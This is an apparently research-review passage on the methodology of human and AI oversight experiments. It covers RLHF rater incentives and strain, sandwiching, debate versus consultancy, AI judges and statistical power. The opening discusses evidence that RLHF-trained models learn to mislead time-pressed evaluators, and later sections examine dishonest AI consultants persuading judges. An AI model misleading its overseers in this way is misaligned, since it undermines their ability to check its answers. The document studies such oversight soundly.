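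Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2025), in *Is the evidence in "Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF" valid?*, later found that the original study's training code cut each reading passage to 482 tokens for the language model and gave the reward model none of it. In most cases the language model lacked the information needed to answer correctly, so it could get a higher reward only by sounding more convincing.

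Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passages and switched to a newer language model that reasoned step by step. Its accuracy rose along with its reward. When they cut the passages again, accuracy fell but the original pattern did not return, so the newer model or its reasoning must also have made a difference. They corrected only one of the three set-ups and did not repeat the human evaluations.

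In a reply in the same post, Wen's team argues that reinforcement learning software commonly cuts text, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates people who have no time to read it. The human results still show that evaluators with little time accepted more mistakes from these particular models after training, but they are much weaker evidence that ordinary RLHF produces such models.

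The time people take to choose may help show how strong their preference is. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) models a decision as a process in which evidence builds up until it reaches a threshold for one of the answers. The stronger the preference, the sooner this happens. The link between response time and preference strength is a theoretical result, and in practice a slow response may just mean that the answers were long or the person was interrupted. A strict time limit would also cut short the slow decisions that indicate weak preferences.

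### Pay, fatigue and distressing material

Pay can affect answers even when raters are honest. Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators 9 dollars for a correct verdict given with full confidence and 1 dollar for a wrong one. A verdict given with 75% confidence earned 4 dollars if correct and 2 dollars if wrong, and "unsure" earned 2 dollars. An evaluator with a 50% chance of being right could therefore expect 5 dollars for claiming full confidence, 3 for claiming 75%, and 2 for answering "unsure".

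Wen and colleagues deliberately discouraged evaluators from answering "unsure", and they warn against treating the confidence figures as true probabilities. The bonuses don't fully explain the evaluators' answers, since they reported 75% confidence for most of the additional wrong programs they accepted after RLHF. Still, the same people might report different levels of confidence if the bonuses were different. In preference studies, researchers can't pay for correctness, and paying raters for each comparison gives them a reason to hurry.

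Raters' standards can drift over time, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits to catch this. If the order of comparisons is random, careless clicking by tired raters mostly pulls win rates towards 50%. Fatigue is a bigger problem if it leads raters to favour one type of answer, such as short ones, because this can change which model wins.

Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that distressing work could have a one-sided effect like this. They hypothesise that raters under sustained strain come to prefer answers that acknowledge feelings immediately, offer unconditional validation and delay practical advice, but they have not measured such a change.

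The evidence of strain on workers comes mainly from content moderation and safety labelling, where workers have viewed large amounts of violent and abusive material, often with insecure contracts and little mental health support. Such strain could affect preference data if the same workers also compare chatbot answers, or if the comparisons involve suicide, abuse or violence. Public sources don't show how often either happens.

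Even a modest effect could matter after training. Suppose, with values chosen only for illustration, that strain affects 20% of ratings and makes those raters 15 percentage points more likely to choose the more validating of two answers. If raters would otherwise choose each answer equally often, they now choose the validating one in 50% + 0.2 × 15% = 53% of comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores then differ by about 0.12. With the same weak penalty as in the earlier reinforcement learning example ($\beta=10$), a model that originally gave both answers equally often would give the validating one about 3.3 times as often as the other.

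A developer could test the hypothesis with records of who made each choice and when. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk suggest checking whether choices drift during a session or after a run of distressing prompts, controlling for topic, model version and changes in instructions. Stable choices would count against the hypothesis.

Outside researchers rarely have these records, so the proposed audit also examines finished models. It uses 200 prompts, some about grief or loneliness and others neutral, and measures features such as how early a reply validates the user's feelings. But a company may have made its chatbot warm on purpose, so researchers can't tell from the replies alone whether strained raters were responsible. The planned pilot compares three training stages of Tulu 3, an open model. It can't test human strain either, because GPT-4o rated the new comparisons used to train the model.

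Researchers could get clearer evidence by randomly assigning people to work under stressful or neutral conditions, then having everyone compare the same answers. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk note that such experiments would need ethical review because they could retraumatise participants.

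## Who the judges are in oversight experiments

In an oversight experiment, accuracy can depend on a judge's knowledge, beliefs and skill at weighing arguments. Four experiments published between 2022 and 2026 used very different judges: hired question-answerers, university debaters, people with firm views about COVID-19, and online panel members who each judged a single case.

### Judges who know less than the model

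Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, tested whether people could get reliable answers out of an unreliable chatbot. They used a design called sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021. Researchers choose a task on which the model is better than the participants but worse than experts. The participants try to do the task with the model's help, and researchers compare their answers with the experts'. The design imitates a future in which AI systems know more than their supervisors, while still letting researchers check the results.

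The labelling company Surge AI hired two groups of five people. One group answered specialised exam questions from the MMLU test. The other answered questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words from the QuALITY dataset, with five minutes for each question. Everyone answered 100 questions with help from an Anthropic chatbot, then another 100 alone. They saw the correct answer after each question, so they could learn when to trust the chatbot.

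In each group, one person did far better unaided than the other four, scoring 84% against 57% on the exam questions and 89% against 49% on the stories. Both also beat the chatbot's best score. Bowman and colleagues left these two out of the analysis. The researchers could not fully rule out cheating, but thought one was unusually good at trivia and the other at speed-reading.

| | Exam questions | Stories |
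|---|---|---|
| Four people, unaided | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Chatbot alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| Four people with the chatbot | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Estimate for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

The exclusions follow from the design, because someone who outperforms the model can't stand in for a supervisor who knows less than it does. But they limit the conclusion to people whom the model outperforms. Bowman and colleagues acknowledge that leaving out the best performers makes it harder to notice cases where the chatbot doesn't help.

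The exclusions probably did not create the benefit. If the person left out of the exam group had gained nothing from the chatbot, the average gain for all five would have been about 15 points instead of 18. The same assumption would lower the story group's average gain from 28 points to 23. To cancel the gain on the exam questions, the excluded person would have had to score 73 points lower with the chatbot than without it.

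Who counts as a suitable judge also changes as models improve. Current models would easily outscore both excluded people on these questions, so both could now take part. The target population in a sandwiching experiment is therefore anyone who knows less than the model, whatever their age, job or country.

### Judges with debating experience

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used 19 New York University employees, who took turns as debaters and judges. Twelve were undergraduates on the university's debating team, six belonged to the research team, and one was a master's student who had studied Jewish legal argument for six years.

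The questions came from a harder part of QuALITY, and this time the judge could not read the story. Two debaters who could read it defended opposing answers. They could quote short passages, which the software marked as genuine. In consultancy, a single adviser had a 50% chance of defending the wrong answer. Judges could ask questions and decide when to stop.

Judges earned the same hourly pay however well they did, but a leaderboard ranked them by their average score:

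$$\text{score}=\log_2(p)-0.05\,t$$

Here $p$ is the judge's final probability for the correct answer, and $t$ is the number of extra rounds they requested. A judge who requests two extra rounds and then gives the correct answer 90% scores −0.25. A judge who gives the wrong answer 90% after two extra rounds scores −3.42. Judges get the best average score by reporting their true confidence, whereas the bonuses that Wen and colleagues paid their programming evaluators rewarded overclaiming.

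When humans did the arguing, judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. Debate lost this advantage when GPT-4 did the arguing, with judges right in 78% of 87 debates and 80% of 76 consultancies. GPT-4 was less persuasive than human consultants when defending the wrong answer. Judges were right in 87% of those consultancies, compared with 60% when the consultant was human.

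The group of judges varied somewhat between conditions. Human debates began in February 2023, but the team added consultancy in June and AI debaters in July, and participants joined and left in the meantime. When Michael and colleagues adjusted for differences between judges, debate with human debaters kept a narrowly significant advantage over consultancy. The adjustment could not remove the effects of practice, and the judges had more experience with human debates than with consultancy. Six of them also belonged to the team testing debate, and they could always tell which method they were using.

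Judges' individual skill made a large difference to accuracy. The best two judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, and everyone in the top half was right at least 90% of the time. Replacing a few of the judges could therefore noticeably change the 84% accuracy.

### Judges chosen for their beliefs

The judges in the story debates had no prior opinion about the answers. Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges who did. They surveyed 650 Americans on Prolific, shortlisted 158 and selected 68. Half held mainstream scientific views about COVID-19, and the other half were sceptics, who believed that the virus was man-made and that vaccines and masks were ineffective.

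The judges decided whether specific claims were true, for example, that men often have higher antibody levels than women after exposure to the virus. GPT-4o argued over three rounds and cited web pages, some of which contained misinformation. Judges could ask it questions but could not consult the sources.

| | Mainstream judges | Sceptical judges | All judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before and after debate | 64.2% → 71.1% | 62.0% → 69.0% | 63.2% → 70.1% |
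| Accuracy before and after consultancy | 63.4% → 55.9% | 59.3% → 64.3% | 61.4% → 60.0% |
| Debate's lead in final accuracy | 15.2 points | 4.7 points | 10.1 points |

Debate raised accuracy by 7 points among both judges with mainstream views and sceptics. Consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate and sceptics more accurate, so debate's lead over consultancy was smaller among sceptics. That 4.7-point lead was not statistically significant, but this does not show that debate fails to help sceptics.

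A possible reason is that mainstream judges seem to have deferred more to a single adviser. When the consultant defended the right answer, mainstream judges were correct in 86% of sessions and sceptics in 82%. When it defended the wrong answer, mainstream judges were correct in 29% and sceptics in 47%. Perhaps people who distrust official advice on vaccines are also harder for a chatbot to persuade. If so, deference to advisers may be the important effect modifier, and a study of a topic other than COVID-19 might need to measure that instead of beliefs about the virus.

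However, the difference between the groups is uncertain. Rahman and colleagues tested directly whether the advantage of debate depended on the judge's beliefs, and the result was not significant (p = 0.13).

The overall 10-point advantage has a different weakness, because the two methods did not have the same judges. All 68 judges did the consultancies first. The team then invited 51 of them to judge debates, favouring those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore a more careful group and had already practised on about seven consultancies each. Their accuracy before the debates was only 2 points higher than the accuracy before the consultancies, so the selection did not favour people who knew much more about COVID-19. It could still have favoured people who were better at following an argument. Comparing the same 51 people under both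 methods, in random order, would remove this problem.

### Judges from an online panel

Carro and colleagues avoided practice effects by having each person judge only once. They recruited about 690 native English speakers on Prolific and kept 507. They removed people who finished too quickly or failed a question about what they had just read, and sometimes removed others at random so that about half the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

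The rise in accuracy mentioned earlier comes from just 92 of these people. In two of the other experiments, participants judged a debate in the same way before discussing it with others, so their first two answers provide a useful check.

| Group | People | Before the debate | After the debate | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate only | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 16.3 points |
| Before discussion with other people | 127 | 52.0% | 63.0% | 11.0 points |
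| Before discussion with two AI models | 105 | 50.5% | 54.3% | 3.8 points |
| **All three** | **324** | **48.5%** | **58.6%** | **10.2 points** |

All three groups came from the same panel and read the same kind of debate, so much of the difference between their gains is probably due to chance. The headline result comes from the group with the largest gain, which was also the only one to start well below 50%. A group that starts low through unlucky guesses will tend to improve on a second attempt even if it learns nothing. About 10 points is therefore a better estimate of the gain than 16.

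Judges who started with the wrong general belief gained the most. In the debate-only group, their accuracy rose from 20% to 44%, while the accuracy of judges who started with the right belief rose from 62% to 70%. The average gain therefore depends on the even mix of right and wrong beliefs that Carro and colleagues created, which may not match the mix in any real group of overseers.

Among 80 other people, consultancy left accuracy roughly unchanged (51.3% before and 48.8% after), although average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Accuracy rose significantly after debate but not after consultancy, which does not by itself show that debate is better. Final accuracy was 9 points higher with debate, but with groups this small the gap could easily be due to chance.

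### What could explain the different results

| | Bowman and colleagues | Michael and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Carro and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Judges** | 10 hired workers, 8 analysed | 19 university employees | 68 Prolific members, 51 of them for debate | 507 Prolific members |
| **Expertise** | Less than the model's | Mostly experienced debaters who had not read the story | Laypeople with firm views | Laypeople unfamiliar with the topic |
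| **Training** | Correct answer after each question | Correct answer after each case, and group feedback sessions | Written guidelines, then about 7 consultancies and 9 debates each | One case each |
| **Incentives** | At least $20 an hour, no reward for accuracy | Hourly pay and a leaderboard | About $16 an hour for the screening survey | On average £10–£20 an hour, depending on the experiment |
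| **Questions** | Exams and timed reading | Stories the judge could not read | COVID-19 claims | Science and technology claims |
| **AI system** | 52-billion-parameter Anthropic chatbot | None, or GPT-4 | GPT-4o | Claude Opus 4.5 |

The hired workers' results should be read separately, because they compare people who had a chatbot with people who had no help. The other three studies compare debate with consultancy. Final accuracy after debate ranged from 58% to 84%, but the lead over consultancy was similar with human debaters (10 points), GPT-4o (10) and Claude Opus 4.5 (9). With GPT-4, accuracy was 2 points lower after debate than after consultancy.

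This pattern fits the idea that levels depend more on who takes part than effects do. The effect clearly changed only once, when GPT-4 replaced the human debaters while the judges still came from the same small group. But each estimate of the lead either is uncertain by 10 points or more or comes from a study whose choice or order of judges favoured debate, so the estimates may agree by coincidence.

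Michael and colleagues may have found the highest accuracy because their judges had better evidence. Those judges saw quotations they knew to be genuine, whereas GPT-4o's judges saw citations they could not check and Claude Opus 4.5's judges saw only the arguments. The university judges also had far more practice, and they could question the debaters, which Carro and colleagues' debate judges could not do.

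The results may also depend on hidden information, since the debaters in the story debates had a text that the judge could not read. Michael and colleagues describe earlier debates about QuALITY stories in which judges could skim the text for 90 seconds, and debate did not significantly improve their accuracy. They suspect the judges learned as much from skimming as from the debaters. But those debates were shorter and did not allow questions, which could also explain the result.

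Tests without hidden information have mostly used AI judges. According to Carro and colleagues, a 2024 study by Kenton and others found that in such tests debate had no consistent advantage over asking the judge directly. Carro and colleagues found that their own human judges improved even though the debaters had no secret text, and suggest that debate helps most when judges learn something new from it. A person who has never heard of mirror molecules can learn from a debate about them, while an AI model has probably been trained on text about them. If this is right, a hidden text is just one way to make sure that the debaters know more than the judge.

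### Whether lay judges can stand in for professional overseers

None of the four experiments tested professionals who might oversee AI in practice, such as engineers who review code or doctors who check medical advice. Studies of AI advice more generally rely on novices too. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies of whether people accept an AI system's advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong. Twenty used novices, and only two used people with experience of the subject or of AI.

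The case for using lay judges is that only the gap in ability between judge and AI matters, so a layperson judging a current model is a good substitute for an expert judging a much more capable future one. The case against is that experts have skills that laypeople lack however large or small the gap is, such as knowing what evidence would settle a question or noticing that an argument has skipped a step.

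The errors that Michael and colleagues found suggest that such skills matter. In 38% of the debates that judges got wrong, they had missed a clear argument from the honest debater. In 25%, they had stopped after a single round, before either side could answer the other. Professionals with good training might avoid many of these mistakes, in which case results from lay judges understate how accurate human oversight could be.

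It is less clear whether lay judges misstate the advantage of debate, because training could also help with consultancy. In 52% of the consultancies that went wrong, the judge failed to get important evidence from a dishonest consultant. The feedback sessions taught ways to get such evidence, for example by asking for quotations from parts of the story the consultant had not mentioned. If training raised accuracy by 5 points with debate and 10 with consultancy, a 10-point lead for debate would shrink to 5.

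Debate may also help judges less when they start out confident. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate led consultancy by 20 points when judges started with low confidence, but by only 7 when they started with high confidence. Carro and colleagues found that less confident judges gained about 4 points more from debate, though this difference was not significant. Professionals who already feel sure of the answer might therefore benefit less than laypeople. But confidence is a poor measure of expertise, and specialists may feel less sure than laypeople because they are more aware of what could be wrong.

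A better test would have professionals and laypeople judge the same cases, with random assignment to debate or consultancy. Doctors and patients could assess the same medical claims, for example. The claims would need to be hard enough that the doctors did not already know the answers, since otherwise neither method could help them much.

### Whether AI judges can stand in for people

AI judges are much cheaper than people. Carro and colleagues collected more than 75,000 AI judgments but only 507 human ones. The large number of AI judgments makes the results precise, but those results are useful as evidence about people only if AI judges respond to debate as people do.

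Rahman and colleagues tested this by having AI models judge the same COVID-19 claims. Some models played a persona with the age, politics, education and COVID-19 beliefs of one of the human judges.

| Judge | Accuracy after debate |
|---|---|
| People | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 69.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B without a persona | 70.7% |
| GPT-4o with a persona unknown to the debaters | 77.3% |
| GPT-4o with a persona known to the debaters | 78.5% |

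GPT-4o without a persona almost exactly matched human accuracy, but it often made different mistakes. It reached the same verdict as the human judge in 67.9% of debates. Two judges with these accuracies would agree 58% of the time even if their mistakes were unrelated:

$$0.701\times 0.698+0.299\times 0.302\approx 0.58$$

Rahman and colleagues compared agreement with 50%, which makes the match look closer than it is. Some agreement above 58% would also arise because some claims are easier than others. Personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7% in consultancy but did not help after debate, where agreement was 66.1%.

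The AI personas' higher accuracy is a reason to consider using them as overseers, but it makes them worse substitutes for people. A model imitating a sceptic should make the same mistakes as the sceptic, and if it answers more accurately, it may be drawing on knowledge that the sceptic lacks.

In this study, debate beat consultancy for every type of judge, so AI judges at least got the direction of the effect right. They were less reliable on the size of the advantage, which was 19 points with Qwen as the judge, nearly twice the figure for human judges.

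In Carro and colleagues' experiments, even the direction of debate's effect could be wrong with a model as judge. Without any instructions about what to believe, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79% after debate. Its final accuracy after consultancy was similar, at 77%. If the team had used this model in place of people, they would have had no evidence that debate helps.

The team also imitated the two groups of human judges by telling the models to hold a true or false belief about the general topic.

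| Judge | True belief, before and after debate | False belief, before and after debate |
|---|---|---|
| People | 61.7% → 70.2% | 20.0% → 44.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 91.4% → 93.4% | 13.1% → 8.1% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.4% → 99.5% | 16.7% → 5.6% |
| GPT-4o | 89.9% → 94.9% | 17.7% → 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97.0% → 100.0% | 3.5% → 20.2% |

Debate helped people with false beliefs most, but it made Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5.2 less accurate when they were instructed to hold false beliefs. The models had to answer from an assigned point of view but revise it if the debate gave them good reason, and Carro and colleagues note that the models may have treated these as conflicting instructions. Some of the results may therefore reflect how a model resolves such conflicts more than how people change their minds.

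Some AI judges also have weaknesses that would distort an experiment. Llama 3.1 8B, without an assigned belief, was right 83% of the time when the argument for the correct statement came first, but only 42% when it came second. Showing every debate in both orders balances out this bias, but the average accuracy still comes from a judge that depends heavily on position.

Researchers can use AI judges to try out instructions or to find questions that are too easy. Before using AI judges to draw a conclusion about people, they would need to compare them with human judges on some of the same cases, under both debate and consultancy. Both methods need checking because the study's conclusion depends on the difference in accuracy between them.

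Sometimes AI judges are the target population, as when a developer plans to use a model's verdicts as training rewards. Results from human judges or other models may then not carry over. Debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 85% to 90% when it had no assigned belief, but lowered that of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B from 72% to 48%. A developer would need to test the specific model that will judge, and repeat the test after replacing or retraining it.

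## How many people, questions and topics a conclusion needs

A study can collect thousands of judgments and still have a small sample, because judgments tend to be alike when they come from the same person or concern the same question. The DICES data that Homan and colleagues analysed contain 101,286 safety verdicts from only 252 people on 1,340 conversations. How well a conclusion generalises to other people or other conversations depends mostly on how many of each the study included.

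### Four sources of variation

Suppose a group of judges all answer the same questions. Their results vary for four reasons:

- some judges are better than others at every kind of question
- some questions are easier than others for everyone
- some judges do unusually well or badly on particular questions, as a nurse might on medical ones (an interaction between people and questions)
- the same judge might answer the same question differently on another day (noise)

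Generalizability theory, a framework from educational testing, measures each of these as a variance. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, applies it to AI raters, and the same reasoning works for people. If $n_p$ people each answer the same $n_q$ questions $k$ times, the variance of their average accuracy is

$$\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{people}}}{n_p}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}}{n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{interaction}}}{n_p\,n_q}+\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{n_p\,n_q\,k}$$

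The first term does not include the number of questions, so only adding people can reduce the variance between people, not collecting more judgments from each person.

The table shows how much this matters when average accuracy is 60%. Its figures are based on an illustrative split of the variance in judgments: 10% from people, 10% from questions, 20% from their interaction and 60% from noise. The standard error is the square root of the variance above, and a 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error.

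| People | Questions | Judgments | Standard error (points) | Standard error if all judgments were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 500 | 5.7 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 500 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 100 | 50 | 5,000 | 2.8 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 10 | 5,000 | 5.0 | 0.7 |
| 500 | 500 (one each) | 500 | 2.2 | 2.2 |

Ten people who answer 500 questions each supply ten times as many judgments as 500 people who answer one each, but they give a less precise result. With ten people, the standard error would stay above 4.9 points however many questions they answered. Having 500 people answer the same ten questions is no more precise.

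Asking the same person the same question again helps least, because it reduces only the noise in that person's answers. In Kishore's worked example, three AI models scored 120 short texts using four wordings of the instructions. When one model scored the texts repeatedly with one wording, the agreement between its scores was about 0.93, where 1 is perfect. But the reliability of a single score was only 0.74 once differences between models and wordings counted as error. Five repeats raised it to 0.78, while four scores spread over two models and two wordings raised it to 0.88. The data are simulated, so they don't show how much real raters vary.

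### The design effect

The intraclass correlation, $\rho$, measures how alike one person's judgments are. It is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between people, or 0.1 in the example above. If each person makes $m$ judgments, the variance of the average is larger than it would be with independent judgments by a factor called the design effect:

$$1+(m-1)\rho$$

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent judgments that would give an equally precise estimate. Rahman and colleagues collected 448 consultancy sessions about COVID-19 claims from 68 judges, or about 6.6 each. If we assume that the correlation $\rho$ between judgments by the same judge is 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 5.6 × 0.1 = 1.56 and the effective sample size is about 287. A correlation of 0.05 would give 350, and 0.2 would give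 211.

The effective sample size can't exceed the number of people divided by $\rho$, the correlation between judgments by the same person, however many judgments each person makes. For 68 people and a correlation of 0.1, the limit is 680. At the same correlation, the 101,286 judgments in DICES carry about as much information as 2,500 independent ones. Weighting a pool to resemble another population usually lowers the effective sample size further.

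The formula applies to levels, such as average accuracy. If the same people try both debate and consultancy, their general ability affects both results and mostly cancels out of the comparison. The remaining uncertainty comes from noise and from differences in how much debate helps each person.

### Whether debate helps one group of judges more

In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate's lead over consultancy was statistically significant among judges with mainstream views on COVID-19 but not among sceptics. This does not establish that the lead was larger for mainstream judges, because two leads of similar size can fall on opposite sides of the significance threshold. Establishing that would require testing the difference between the two leads.

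| Judges | Correct after debate | Correct after consultancy | Debate's lead | Standard error of the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 71.1% of 232 sessions | 55.9% of 227 | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Sceptical | 69.0% of 216 | 64.3% of 221 | 4.7 | 4.5 |
| All | 70.1% of 448 | 60.0% of 448 | 10.1 | 3.2 |

These standard errors treat the sessions as independent. The gap between the leads is 15.2 − 4.7 = 10.5 points, with a standard error of √(4.4² + 4.5²), or about 6.3. This gives a z-score of 1.7, below the usual threshold of 1.96. The 95% interval runs from about −2 to 23 points, so the lead could be much larger among mainstream judges or about the same in both groups.

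This agrees with Rahman and colleagues' own test, which was not significant. They estimated that the effect of debate on the odds of a correct answer was 1.55 times as large for mainstream judges, with a 95% interval from 0.87 to 2.74, where 1 means no difference. The paper's abstract nonetheless describes the improvement as "most significant for judges with mainstream beliefs".

The evidence for the overall lead of 10.1 points is stronger, with a z-score of 3.2. The z-score would still be 2.5 if debate and consultancy had the design effects that a correlation of 0.1 implies and none of the differences between judges cancelled out. Chance is therefore unlikely to explain the overall lead. Practice and the selection of the debate judges still could, and more sessions would not rule them out.

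### Whether debate beats consultancy

In Carro and colleagues' debate-only group, 38 of the 92 people were right before the debate and 53 were right after it. Nineteen switched from the wrong answer to the right one, and four switched the other way. If switches in either direction were equally likely, a split this uneven would occur about 0.3% of the time. Carro and colleagues report p = 0.028 after correcting for their many other tests. After consultancy, 16 of 80 people switched to the right answer and 18 switched to the wrong one.

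The significant before-and-after result does not compare debate with consultancy. A direct comparison can use either final accuracy or the change in accuracy. In the table below, "all debate judges" refers to 324 people, including those who went on to discuss the debate.

| Comparison | Debate | Consultancy | Difference (points) | z-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final accuracy, debate-only judges | 57.6% | 48.8% | 8.9 | 1.2 |
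| Change in accuracy, debate-only judges | +16.3 | −2.5 | 18.8 | 2.1 |
| Final accuracy, all debate judges | 58.6% | 48.8% | 9.9 | 1.6 |
| Change in accuracy, all debate judges | +10.2 | −2.5 | 12.7 | 1.6 |

The difference in final accuracy between the 92 debate-only judges and the consultancy group has a 95% interval from −6 to 24 points (p = 0.24), so it is not established. The difference in how much their accuracy changed looks stronger, but it is probably inflated because the debate-only group started 10 points lower. When all the debate judges are included, the starting accuracies are much closer and both comparisons give p-values of about 0.1, which is suggestive but not strong evidence that debate is better.

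More debate judges would add little precision, because most of the uncertainty comes from the 80 people in the consultancy group. Even with an unlimited number of debate judges, the standard error of the difference in final accuracy would be 5.6 points.

Debate's advantage over consultancy may lie mainly in protecting people from a misleading adviser. Among people who started with the right answer, 84% kept it after a debate and 56% after consultancy. Among those who started with the wrong answer, 35% corrected it after a debate and 41% after consultancy. In Rahman and colleagues' study, mainstream judges abandoned a correct answer in 8.6% of debates and 22.9% of consultancies. This pattern comes from looking through finished results, so it needs a test on new participants.

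### Power for effects and for interactions

A study's power is the probability that it will produce a significant result if an effect of a given size exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. A study that compares two separate groups, with one judgment per person, needs about 385 people in each group to detect a rise in accuracy from 50% to 60% with that power.

An interaction, in which a method's effect depends on who the judge is, is much harder to detect than an overall effect. The study has to estimate the effect separately in two groups and subtract one estimate from the other. Each estimate uses half the people, which doubles its variance, and the subtraction doubles the variance again. The same number of people therefore gives a standard error twice as large. In Rahman and colleagues' study, the standard error was 3.2 points for the overall lead and 6.3 for the gap between groups.

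| What the study tries to detect | People needed for 80% power |
|---|---|
| Debate raises accuracy by 10 points | 770 |
| Debate's effect differs by 10 points between two equal-sized groups | 3,100 |
| Debate's effect differs by 5 points between two equal-sized groups | 12,300 |

Detecting an interaction half as large as the main effect takes 16 times as many people as detecting the main effect itself. A study with enough people to show that debate works may therefore have too few to identify which factors change the size of its effect.

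If the true gap between mainstream and sceptical judges were 10.5 points, a study the size of Rahman and colleagues' would find it significant only about 38% of the time. Reaching 80% would take roughly 2,500 independent sessions instead of 896. Underpowered studies also exaggerate the effects they detect. Here an observed gap had to be at least 12.4 points to count as significant, so any significant result would have overstated a true gap of 10.5.

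Carro and colleagues' power analysis found that 200 people would be enough to detect an interaction between the protocol and judges' prior beliefs, assuming a "medium" effect. The word "medium" is misleading when answers are either right or wrong. In a simple comparison of two methods and two groups, a medium interaction by this convention means that the effect of debate differs between the groups by about 50 percentage points. A gap of 10 or 15 points would matter a great deal in practice, and a study planned this way would probably miss it.

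### More raters or more items

With a fixed budget, researchers can collect many ratings each of a few items or a few ratings each of many items. Studies conflict on which is better.

Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024), in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, favour more ratings per item. They simulated comparisons between a model whose answers matched the spread of human ratings and a slightly worse one, then checked how often a significance test could tell them apart. For many common measures, even 5–10 ratings per item were too few. When the total number of ratings was held constant, using fewer items with as many as 100 ratings each could make a result more reproducible.

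For machine translation, Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*, recommend collecting one rating per item on as many items as the budget allows, rather than several ratings per item on fewer items. They wanted a ranking of translation systems that would stay the same when someone repeated the study. They had professional translators mark errors in the output of 13–15 systems, then simulated repeated studies from those ratings.

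*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) also found that spreading labels across items beat concentrating them at all 15 combinations of budget and dataset it tested, although it warns against treating this as a universal rule. A second extra label on the same item still helped, but less than half as much as the first.

Much of the conflict probably arises because the studies measure different things. An average over items, such as a system's mean score, is most precise when each rating goes to a new item, because rating an old item again reduces only part of the error that rating a new one would. But one rating can't show whether people disagree about an item, so researchers who want to know whether a model reproduces the spread of human opinion need many ratings of each item.

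The amount of disagreement matters too. The English-Chinese translators' rankings of the systems had a correlation of only 0.29 on a single document, but 0.85 across all the documents that two translators had both rated. Their disagreements were mostly about particular documents and averaged out over many of them. Disagreements about values may not average out, because a rater who dislikes refusals will dislike them in every conversation.

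Neither kind of advice specifies how many people a study needs. Ten ratings on each of a thousand items could come from ten people or from ten thousand. Riley and colleagues used the same six or seven translators per language pair in all their simulated studies, so a ranking that was stable across those studies might still change with different translators.

Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, examined what happens when an analysis ignores who gave each rating. They repeatedly drew new samples of items and raters from existing datasets, either keeping each rater's judgments together or treating the ratings of different items as unrelated. In the DICES dataset, with 5,000 ratings, the p-value for a difference in accuracy between two simulated models was 0.045 when they kept each rater's judgments together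 and 0.019 when they did not.

The effect was larger in a dataset of toxic comments, where the same raters had judged batches of 20 comments. 500 ratings seemed enough to detect the difference in accuracy when the analysis ignored the batches, but it took 2,500 when the analysis allowed for them. One rating per item was best for accuracy, but for average error the best number rose from 9 to 20 once the analysis allowed for batches.

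A study's effective number of raters also depends on how evenly they share the work. Riley and colleagues recommend giving everyone an equal share. If one of ten raters does half the work and the other nine split the rest equally, differences between raters add as much variance to the result as they would with only 3.6 equally busy raters. Platforms that let people do as many tasks as they like can easily produce such an uneven split.

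Recruiting new people costs money, so one judgment per person is not always the best use of a budget. If recruiting and training a person costs $C$ times as much as one judgment, and questions are plentiful, the most precise average comes from giving each person

$$m=\sqrt{C\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

judgments. With a correlation of 0.1 and a recruitment cost equal to four judgments, the answer is six. If training costs as much as 100 judgments, it is 30. Studies that train their raters heavily therefore have a reason to use fewer people, but few budgets would justify asking each person for thousands of judgments if the aim is to learn about people in general.

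### Questions and topics are samples too

Researchers rarely want to know only about the questions they happened to use. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) treats both its raters and its writing tasks as samples from larger sets because it aims to generalise beyond them. A mixed-effects model does the same for an oversight experiment. For judge $j$ and question $q$, it could take the form

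$$\ln\frac{P(\text{correct})}{P(\text{wrong})}=\beta_0+u_j+v_q+(\beta_1+s_j+t_q)\times\text{debate}$$

where "debate" is 1 for a debate and 0 for consultancy. The terms $u_j$ and $v_q$ allow some judges to be more accurate and some questions to be easier. $\beta_1$ is the average effect of debate, while $s_j$ and $t_q$ allow debate to help some judges more than others and to work better on some questions. The model estimates how much each of these varies and widens the margin of error around $\beta_1$ accordingly.

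Rahman and colleagues' models include $u_j$ but none of the other three varying terms. Their margins of error therefore account for differences in judges' general accuracy, but not for differences between claims or for debate helping some judges more than others within the same belief group. The 896 sessions covered 121 claims, so each claim appeared in about seven sessions on average. If debate worked unusually well on some claims, the true uncertainty is larger than reported.

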